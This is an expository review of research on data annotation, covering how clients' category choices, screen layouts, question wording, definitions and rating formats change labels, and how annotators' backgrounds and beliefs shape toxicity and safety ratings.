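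In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people. In 2009 the ImageNet team had removed the nouns that WordNet's definitions described as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or slurs, but some racial and sexual slurs remained. For the review, twelve graduate students marked more than half of the categories (1,593) as unsafe. Some of the words were offensive in themselves. Others, such as those for religion or sexual orientation, could cause offence when applied to a stranger's photograph. The unsafe categories contained about 600,000 images.

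Of the other 1,239 categories, Yang and colleagues considered only 158 to be visual. A photograph cannot show whether someone is a philanthropist, for example. If several annotators agree that a man in a picture looks like one, they probably share a stereotype.

Yang and colleagues planned to remove all the unsafe categories and recommended that developers use only the 158 visual ones. This correction also relied on a small group. The twelve students came from four countries but all belonged to one university department. The researchers acknowledged that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and were preparing a way for visitors to the ImageNet website to report more categories.

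The old categories may have affected fewer models than these numbers suggest. Much of the research on ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

Race and gender have remained common categories in face datasets. Miceli and colleagues cite Scheuerman and colleagues' finding that image datasets generally present such categories as indisputable. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) examines how consistently computer vision uses racial categories. The fieldwork offers a small example of inconsistency. On one platform that Miceli and Posada studied, an American client's options were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, the last only for faces whose race the annotator could not identify. The table compares how this scheme and the one from Sofia would classify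 four imaginary people.

| Person's origin | Bulgarian client's scheme | American client's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Japanese | Asian |
| Jakarta | No obvious label | Asian |
| Damascus | Caucasian, or no obvious label | White or Ambiguous |
| Lagos | Afroamerican, though not American | African American, though not American |

A developer who wanted to combine the two datasets would have to merge the Chinese, Japanese and Korean labels into "Asian". After that, nobody could use the labels to check whether a model made more mistakes with Korean faces than with Japanese ones.

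Miceli and Posada trace the American client's list to the groups that US law protects from discrimination, which suggests that the client wanted to limit its legal risk. Many of the Latin American annotators they interviewed said this kind of classification made no sense to them. The founder of the Sofia company considered the face project one of its most controversial, but doubted that clients would spend time or money on such concerns.

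### Why clients seldom recruit for diversity

Clients attribute their choices to cost and practicality. *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (Kapania and Taylor, 2023) reports on interviews with 16 machine-learning practitioners and a survey of 44. The practitioners had thoughtful views about how annotators' backgrounds matter, but they rarely designed their projects to account for those backgrounds.

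*A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023), by a co-author of the study, summarises practitioners' reasons. Many hired annotators through outside platforms and knew little about them. Privacy rules and company policies made it hard to ask. Deadlines were short, labels were expensive, and teams in new fields wanted a working product before they thought about who had labelled the data. Some wanted a varied pool of annotators but could not decide which social categories should count. Clients often selected annotators by language or location and seldom by relevant experience.

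Some of these reasons are good. A contractor may not want to have to tell a client their religion or sexuality to get a job labelling comments. Practitioners also had to consider annotators' wellbeing in tasks with harmful content, and the people best able to recognise abuse of their own group may also be hurt most by it.

Other practitioners said that their tasks had definite answers, so it did not matter who gave them. For some tasks this is probably right. But a client who is sure of the answer may train annotators until they all give it, which leaves no data on whether people see the matter differently. According to Wang, practitioners often treated annotators' subjectivity as a bias to reduce. Under time pressure, they also resolved inconsistent labels themselves. A client's outlook can therefore enter a dataset through both the choice of categories and the decisions on disputed items.

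Sixteen interviews and 44 survey responses can identify reasons like these, but they can't establish how common those reasons are in the industry. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 research papers from 2020 to 2025 and criticised the field for treating disagreement as technical noise. Their team includes researchers from the practitioner study and the Venezuelan fieldwork, so it isn't surprising that they see the problem similarly.

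### Asking annotators to explain themselves

A client who doesn't know which traits matter could ask the annotators. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call reflexive annotating, in which annotators explain how their background shaped each judgment. Thirty crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity and gave a short explanation. Five later took part in hour-long interviews.

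The explanations revealed differences that a demographic form would not record. One Black woman referred to her gender when criticising the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when criticising the beauty advertisement. Of two women who read the same line about beauty, one said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other took it to mean that she was not pretty enough.

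A few participants noticed things they had missed. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but realised on rereading it that the requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. However, all thirty participants used the reflexive method, so the study cannot show whether she noticed this because she had thought about her identity or whether a second reading would have been enough.

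The method was demanding. Participants took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts, which cost £4.80 per person at the study's rate of £9 an hour. Part of that time went on introductory exercises that an annotator might need to do only once. The emotional strain would be harder to reduce. One man found it upsetting to remember his childhood, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another participant was uneasy about sharing personal information until she was reassured about privacy. Some participants gave very short answers, and one man's whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a refusal to put in more effort, though those participants could also have just been in a hurry.

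Even here, the researchers had chosen most of the categories. They defined fairness, selected the first three parts of identity and supplied a list of others, which participants could extend. One woman explained that people on low incomes might feel excluded by the beauty advertisement, but tagged the passage with her gender. Some people apparently pick a familiar label even when they could choose a better one. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases.

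### Western instructions and annotators elsewhere

In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a broader theory of who shapes labels, without new data. They start from the complaint that psychology has drawn conclusions about humanity mostly from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They argue that technologists in those societies write the instructions for data labelling, while people in poorer countries do most of the work. For legal and policy reasons, the instructions often use "state categories" of race and gender, the categories used on censuses and official forms.

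Smart and colleagues ask whether this creates an "inverse WEIRD" effect, in which annotators misjudge pictures and texts from societies they do not live in. The idea is plausible, but it does not fit well with the claim that clients impose their own view, because if the instructions determined every label, where the annotators lived would not matter.

Both effects are possible if instructions set the available labels and annotators must still judge unclear items themselves. An annotator in Caracas cannot add "friendly rudeness" to a Californian client's scheme, but may still understand the message about the donkey differently from an annotator in Leeds. Smart and colleagues also discuss annotators' guesses about what the client wants. These guesses could hide such differences, so similar labels from two countries would not prove that people there see things the same way.

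The fieldwork gives good evidence that clients usually choose the categories, at least in the companies and platforms that researchers visited. It cannot show how much a different choice would have changed a model. Miceli and colleagues did not train one face recognition model on the Sofia labels and another on labels from a different scheme. A model may have learned from other data to separate Spanish from Chinese despite the "foreign language" label, and the product may not need the distinction. Measuring the effect of the categories requires changing them while keeping the items and the annotators comparable.

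## Experiments that change the categories or the question

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Annotation Sensitivity* that labels can change even when the categories and their definitions stay the same. They changed only the layout of the screens that annotators saw.

The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts for labelling tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could label a tweet as either, both or neither. The same 3,000 tweets appeared in every layout, and three annotators labelled each tweet in each layout.

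Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels pooled from all five. The table gives the classifiers' balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on positive labels and accuracy on negative labels, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
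| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

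The single screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the boxes in the opposite order.

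Annotators who went through their tweets twice used each label more when its question came first. They may have been tired by the second round, which could involve reading 50 tweets again.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If the share of tweets that individual annotators call hateful has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two groups of 180 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between 29.6% and 28.2% is smaller than that, although Kern and colleagues report it as statistically significant. The ranges of about 7 points across all five layouts are much less likely to be due to chance.

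The effect on the models' accuracy was modest, with a variation of two or three points. The models were versions of BERT, a small language model with about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The effect was clearer in their individual predictions. For offensive language, the single-screen model agreed less with the other four models than those four did with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90).

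Models did not do best on test labels from the layout they were trained on, although they should have if each layout had taught them a different idea of offensiveness. Whichever layout they were trained on, models generally did worse at predicting offensive labels from the single screen. A developer could therefore improve a model's reported accuracy by collecting the test labels differently, without changing the model.

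Layout effects do not always go in the same direction. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, annotators also labeled more hate speech when the hate speech question came first (46.6% against 39.3%). But the single screen produced more offensive labels than separate screens, the reverse of the later result. A fixed correction would therefore not work for layout either.

Language models now do some of this labelling, and layout affects them differently from people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers varied whether they asked about the two categories together or separately, showed one tweet or six at a time, and asked for a confidence score. Asking about both categories together, with offensive language first, raised the models' share of offensive labels by 2.7 points, whereas putting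 both on a single screen had lowered human annotators' share by 6 points. A client who has tested a layout on human annotators still has to test it on an AI annotator.

Repeating the labelling with only one design would also have made the models look more consistent than they were. When Reiter and colleagues repeated a request unchanged, median agreement between the runs was 0.91, but it fell to 0.76 when they changed the design. Their measure of agreement, like alpha, corrects for chance.

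### Asking for facts or for a verdict

The forum could ask annotators whether a message contains an insult, or whether it breaks a rule against insults. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two questions often get different answers, even though the answers should match if the rule bans only insults.

The researchers wrote four rules: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for pets in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features. The pet code, for instance, banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Some annotators reported which of these features a dog in a picture had, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if they reported any of the three. Other annotators read the rule, decided whether the dog broke it and then gave their reasons. Each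 rule had 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 annotators answered each version of the question for each item.

The share of annotators whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 percentage points for the average outfit or comment and by about 20 for the average meal or dog. Asking about features usually led more annotators to give answers that implied a violation. Someone might call a dog large when describing it but hesitate to say that it had to leave the building.

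Some of this gap could arise because errors add up across questions. An annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 5% of questions about features has three chances to make that mistake with each dog, and would find a violation in 14% of acceptable dogs. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because annotators who had not seen the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that people who saw the rule had more context. To test this, they had a third group report features after learning what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed from the verdicts. The added context made no detectable difference for meals and pets, and for comments it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. It also made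 no difference whether people were asked if an item complied with the rule or if it broke it, or whether they were asked for their reasons before the verdict.

The researchers suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. The direction of the results fits this explanation, but the experiment did not measure what harm annotators thought a mistake could cause.

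When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately, the share with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. The figure for comments is weak evidence, because a test with the usual 5% threshold can flag up to 5% of items by chance. But with only 20 annotators in each group, the test would miss most gaps smaller than about 30 points, so many other comments could have been affected. Of the meals on which at least a fifth of annotators disagreed with the rest, 63% had significantly different labels.

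The gap carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the verdicts of people who had seen the rule. The models trained on features were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels, or from removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the smaller one on verdicts improved it by 5.5%, though these results varied a lot between training runs.

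These models, unlike those of Kern and colleagues, did better when the training and test labels came from the same question. This is probably because the question changed what the labels meant, whereas the layouts mostly changed how readily people used them.

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the verdicts as correct because such a system is meant to judge as people would, but the accuracy figures do not prove that the verdicts were right. A landlord who wanted every large dog excluded might instead conclude that the annotators were too lenient. If the researchers had tested the models on labels for features, the ranking would probably have been reversed. A forum has to decide whether it wants a record of the insult in the donkey message or a judgment about whether to hide the message.

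The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data. The researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than on a real forum. Unlike Kern and colleagues, they also did not randomly assign people to the versions. They released batches for each version in turn on Mechanical Turk and barred anyone who had done one version of a task from doing another. The difference remained after they controlled for demographics, but only some annotators had provided that information.

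### Swapping one definition for another

A client can also keep a category's name and change what it covers. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They used three language models as annotators, which let them keep the annotator exactly the same. They took competing definitions of six concepts from published research and had each model label the same texts under each definition. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing the requirements.

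Switching between definitions of protest changed an average of 40% of the labels from Gemma, one of the models, while rewording a definition changed 6%. Gemma counted 9% of the texts as protests under the strictest definition and 69% under the broadest. One text, about nurses picketing a hospital during a strike, was a protest under the 2021 edition of a well-known codebook but not under the 2024 edition, which excludes labour strikes. All three models changed their labels accordingly. A dataset's "protest" column could therefore include or omit the nurses depending on which edition was used.

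Hate speech labels seemed far less sensitive to the definition. Changing it altered only 3% to 5% of the labels, compared with 1% to 2% for rewording. But the researchers had drawn these texts at random, whereas they had deliberately included borderline cases among the texts about protests. No model labelled more than 3.3% of the random texts as hate speech under any definition. As with agreement between annotators, a close match means little when nearly every text belongs to one category. The results therefore do not show that a client can take less care over how it defines hate speech.

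### Replacing a doctor's grade with a patient's report

Radiologists still commonly describe the severity of knee arthritis with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which they assign from an X-ray. The grade was developed in the 1950s using white British patients, a population that Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes as "not very diverse". Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, so some doctors have looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

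A team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested whether the radiologists' grade failed to capture something inside the knee. On a standard questionnaire, Black patients in the test sample had pain scores that were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the grade reduced this difference to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the gap.

The researchers then trained a model on about 25,000 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient had reported. Adjusting for the model's score instead of the grade reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43% of the original gap. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the grade left out.

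The improvement remained when the team sorted the model's scores into five levels to match the grades, so it did not come from the scores being finer. The model also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it was not simply inferring patients' race from their X-rays and using that to predict their pain.

The team next trained one model on data with no Black patients and others on equally large, mixed groups. The model trained without Black patients still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, and the models trained on mixed groups accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. Changing the label therefore helped by itself, and including varied patients roughly doubled the benefit.

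The researchers replaced a specialist's description of the X-ray with the patient's own report of pain. They did not compare radiologists from different backgrounds, so the study is not evidence for a more diverse team of radiologists. A more varied team applying the same grade would presumably have left out the same signs of pain. Removing Black patients from the training data removed both their knee X-rays and their pain reports, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the model had needed.

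Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because it depends on many things that an X-ray cannot show. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. But the choice of label could greatly affect who is considered for surgery. The team simulated a rule under which patients are considered for knee replacement if they have both severe pain and a severe X-ray. Using the model's score rather than the grade to define a severe X-ray raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

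### Scoring answers or comparing them

Developers of chat models can have annotators score each answer separately or choose between two answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the largest decision in collecting preference data and says that developers commonly train on comparisons.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and direct comparisons for the same answers. They converted the scores into preferences, so that an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4, and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods gave different results 59% of the time.

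That figure probably overstates the problem. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. People also disagree when the method stays the same. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 63% agreement. Scored the same way, the two methods also agree 63% of the time. Much of the apparent effect of the method may therefore be ordinary disagreement.

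Even one person's answers can change within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before 68% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect on a chat model. They trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the answers picked by the comparison-trained reward model won 45% of the time and those picked by the score-trained one won 39%. When people scored the answers instead, that advantage disappeared. A developer's conclusion about which training method was better could therefore depend on how people judged the results.

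*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found little difference between training on scores and training on comparisons in much larger reward models, with 70 billion parameters. Annotators scored two answers and then compared them. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the better of two answers, the best model trained on scores got 93.0% and the best trained from scratch on comparisons got 92.7%. Comparisons did this well only when training took account of how strongly annotators preferred an answer, and the result fell to 91.5% when every preference was treated as equal.

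However, the researchers had removed the hardest-to-judge pairs from the comparison data. They excluded 10% because annotators' answers were too far apart and 22% because there was no overall preference. The form of the question probably matters most for these pairs.

The annotators in that study also could not rate two valid answers as equally good. The researchers wanted to stop people from avoiding a choice, but removing a neutral option can create a preference where none existed. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries and chose "no preference" every time that option was offered. Without it, the model's answers produced a ranking of countries. People may behave differently, but a dataset of forced choices cannot show whether they do.

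The wording of a comparison can also affect what a model learns. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed only the question that people answered when comparing examples of behaviour, writing each new version to fit a particular mathematical assumption about how people form preferences. A system trained under the same assumption reached near-optimal behaviour more often with the new questions than with a neutral one. Rewording the material that people judge may also have an effect, but the evidence is thin. In a survey of 15 people for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), two pairs of prompts with the same meaning got average harm scores that differed by 17.7 points out of 100, and only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

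Some developers give a model written principles to follow instead of collecting a label for every answer, but the wording of those principles still matters. Kyrychenko and Bogucka (2025), in *C3AI*, found that positively phrased principles matched people's preferences better than negatively phrased ones, but that the models they fine-tuned followed the negative ones better. A developer who chose the positive wording because people preferred it might therefore get a model that followed its principles less well.

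### Whether the effects carry over to large chat models

The clearest evidence that changing the question put to annotators changes the resulting model comes from small classifiers. Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 2,250 tweets, and Balagopalan and colleagues used similarly small models. The effect may be weaker in large chat models, which are trained on far more text before any preference data. A chat model may already have learned several definitions of hate speech, and a developer can specify which one it should use. Large developers also combine data from many projects, so the effects of different annotation layouts may partly cancel out.

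There are also reasons to expect the effects to persist. Labels that all come from one question have a consistent slant, and a more capable model may learn that slant more precisely. Fine-tuning could turn even a small error in a reward model into a consistent pattern in the trained model's behavior.

An experiment with AI annotators comes closer to how developers now build training data. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 15,406 chatbot answers in five formats: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and two kinds of comparison. For each format, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the best-rated answers.

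The formats led to very different training data. When the researchers kept answers for only the top 10% of prompts, the sets chosen under two formats overlapped by an average of 2%. This was partly because "accept or reject" left several answers tied for best in more than three quarters of prompts, and the researchers broke ties at random. Yet no format produced reliably better models. Models trained on "accept or reject" did slightly worse than those trained on scores from 1 to 5 in all 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points in how often a model's answers won.

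This gives some reassurance about the overall quality of a model's answers, but much less evidence about whose judgments the model reproduces. Two chatbots could have the same win rate even if one refused to join in with the joke about the donkey and the other played along. The results for the 70-billion-parameter reward models have the same limitation, because RewardBench measures whether a model picks the answer that the benchmark's creators consider better.

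None of these experiments varied both the annotators' backgrounds and the question. Kern and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and Balagopalan and colleagues only in the United States and Canada. A separate label for friendly rudeness might make much more difference to people who insult their friends every day than to people who would never use the label.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign annotators from several backgrounds to two category schemes, fine-tune the same large chat model on each set of labels, and compare how the resulting models treat disputed messages. They would also need a second batch of labels from different annotators under one of the schemes, to separate the effect of the categories from the differences that appear whenever new people label the same material.

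## Rating studies: how differently people label the same material

People labeling the same messages using the same categories disagree on some of the labels. Researchers have measured these differences by recording annotators' backgrounds, and in a few cases their beliefs, along with their labels. Traits such as race and age explain little of the variation, but the differences between groups can be large enough to matter.

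### Beliefs about race and speech

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs predict what they find toxic. They recruited 641 Americans through Mechanical Turk and had each rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five contained swearing not aimed at any group, including a complaint about mosquito bites. The other five were in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and contained neither swearing nor prejudice. The participants then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes.

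The table shows how some of these characteristics correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A positive number means people with more of the characteristic found the posts more offensive, and a dash means there was no significant correlation.

| Annotator's characteristic | Anti-Black posts | Swearing | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
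| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 | – |
| Attachment to tradition | −0.21 | 0.25 | – |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 | – |

Squaring the correlation between a factor and the ratings gives the share of the variation in ratings that the factor accounts for. Annotators' racist beliefs accounted for 26% of the variation in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts, politics for 14%, and race for only about 1%. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white annotators 3.59. Race's share was low partly because only 13% of the annotators were Black, but with the same gap in ratings it would still have been only about 2% if the pool had been half Black and half white.

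The link with racist beliefs arises partly because the questionnaire and the posts covered some of the same views. The questionnaire measured whether people denied racial inequality or resented minorities, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism. Someone who agrees with a statement is unlikely to find it offensive. The correlations also use each person's average over five posts, which reduces the noise in single labels and makes the shares larger than they would be for one post.

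Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to an ordinary labelling project, in which 173 annotators labelled 571 posts, mostly from existing toxicity datasets. Six people labelled each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. People with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the link was weaker, perhaps because the researchers now measured each attitude with a single question. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of these posts in either study. A client who recruited only for racial variety could therefore miss the differences of opinion that affect the labels most.

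Sap and colleagues then compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. On posts in African American English, the correlation was 0.08 higher for white annotators than for Black ones, and 0.22 higher for women than for men. They conclude that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do.

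The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The difference between 0.29 and 0.17 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can't establish that Perspective's scores were too low. People who scored low on racist beliefs may have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, which would leave little variation for any classifier to match. Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study.

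### Annotators from the group under discussion

Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested whether people judge comments about their own group differently. They formed three pools of American annotators: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five people from each pool labelled each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

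On average, the pools differed little. The LGBTQ pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.04 times the control pool's, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The largest difference was over threats. The African American pool's odds of labeling a comment a threat were 1.40 times the control pool's, though it was slightly less likely to label a comment an insult.

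These averages hide disagreements in opposite directions. Four of the five control annotators labelled a comment from someone who feared for gay relatives as toxic, but nobody in the LGBTQ pool did. For a comment asking what a gay man sacrifices by becoming a priest, the numbers were reversed. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the largest disagreements. Each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. The specialised pools' ratings were higher about as often as they were lower.

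It is hard to tell how much of that 12% is due to identity. If individual labels for a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two groups of five people drawn from the same pool will differ by at least a point on about 11% of comments. A second control pool would have shown how often such gaps arose by chance. Comments with a large gap were more likely to mention an identity group than comments with no gap (71% against about 49%), which suggests that annotators' identity matters. But comments about race and sexuality may also divide people within every pool, which would make large gaps more likely by chance.

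Recruitment could have hidden some differences. All the annotators were aged 18 to 35, and the company that recruited them picked those who scored highest on 50 screening questions with set answers. People who understood toxicity differently from the question writers were less likely to be selected, though the researchers left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening.

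### Four datasets with detailed annotator information

Several newer datasets allow more detailed comparisons. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety labels for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compares labels of offensive language from eight world regions. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset labeled by samples of people that matched the US population by sex, age and race. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records people's chats with language models and their ratings of the answers.

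| Dataset | Annotators | Material | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 in the US | 350 chatbot conversations | 123, or 104 after quality checks |
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India | 990 chatbot conversations | 60 to 70 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 in 21 countries | 4,554 online comments | At least 24 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262 in the US | 1,500 Reddit comments | 8.7 on average |
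| POPQUORN, politeness | 506 in the US | 3,718 emails | 6.7 on average |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations with 21 models | One person per conversation |

In POPQUORN, Black annotators rated the same Reddit comments about 0.29 points more offensive on a five-point scale than white annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably, although women in Sap and colleagues' larger group had found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men had. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with degrees rated emails about 0.14 points less polite than people without degrees did. Black annotators rated the emails as more polite than white annotators did, so their higher offensiveness ratings were not simply a result of judging everything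 more harshly.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the scores the Reddit comments had received in an earlier project. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, but Black and Asian annotators' averages correlated at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the earlier annotators were probably white.

A simpler explanation is that Black annotators' average ratings are noisier because they come from fewer labels. In a representative American sample, about six of a comment's 8.7 labels would come from white annotators and about one from a Black annotator. The reliability of an average of n labels is roughly nα/[1 + (n − 1)α], where α is Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.29 for these comments, so the reliability is 0.71 for six labels and 0.29 for one. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so if both groups had identical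 views, the correlation for Black annotators would be about 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71) = 0.42, almost exactly what Pei and Jurgens found.

In D3CODE, annotators from the same region usually agreed with one another slightly more than with annotators from elsewhere. On a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, for example, annotators in sub-Saharan Africa had an agreement of 0.14 with one another and 0.10 with everyone else. Annotators in the region that included China and South Korea agreed no more with one another than with outsiders. Davani and colleagues also sorted annotators into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, so some groups agreed more than any region did and others less.

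Most annotators from North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a comment objecting to transgender athletes offensive, but there was no such majority in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia or the Indian region. The regions therefore did not divide neatly into the West and everywhere else. This split is too weak a basis for a cultural theory, because each region supplied as few as three labels per comment. Even if exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight regions would split four against four 27% of the time by chance.

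All the comments in D3CODE were in English. Annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6% of them, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. It seems unlikely that North Americans really understood less. Annotators elsewhere may have been more willing to guess. When people label text in a foreign language, a wrong guess about its meaning can look like a cultural difference.

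In DICES-350, the client's experts, who write annotators' guidelines, gave a different label from the majority of annotators for 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". Comparisons between demographic groups were less clear. Latine annotators agreed with one another most on one measure, and white annotators agreed most on two others.

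Quality checks can also change who is in an annotator pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. Someone who labels everything "safe" may be careless or may sincerely find nothing harmful in the conversations.

Each participant in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so participants did not rate the same items. The data can still show whether people from different places prefer different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. The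 topics people discussed also affected the rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. A group of 100 white Americans tended to choose a model that suited the US population as a whole better than a representative group's choice did, but suited non-white Americans worse. No model pleased most people, and even the one Americans chose most often came first only 45% of the time when up to three other models answered the same prompt.

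### How much demographics explain

The 6.2% limit mentioned earlier, which Wang and colleagues calculated as a share of the disagreement over the same item, comes from D3CODE. The highest share for any single trait was 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Two randomly chosen annotators agreed on 63% to 71% of items, depending on the dataset. Sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points, so two people of the same race or age group would still disagree on roughly a third of the items.

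Several traits together can explain more than any one of them. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that demographic factors accounted for about 8% of the variance in labels of sexism in tweets, and that the tweets' content was the main influence. This 8% is a share of all the variation, including differences between tweets, whereas Wang and colleagues looked only at disagreement over the same item. If content accounted for half of the total, demographics would account for about 16% of the rest.

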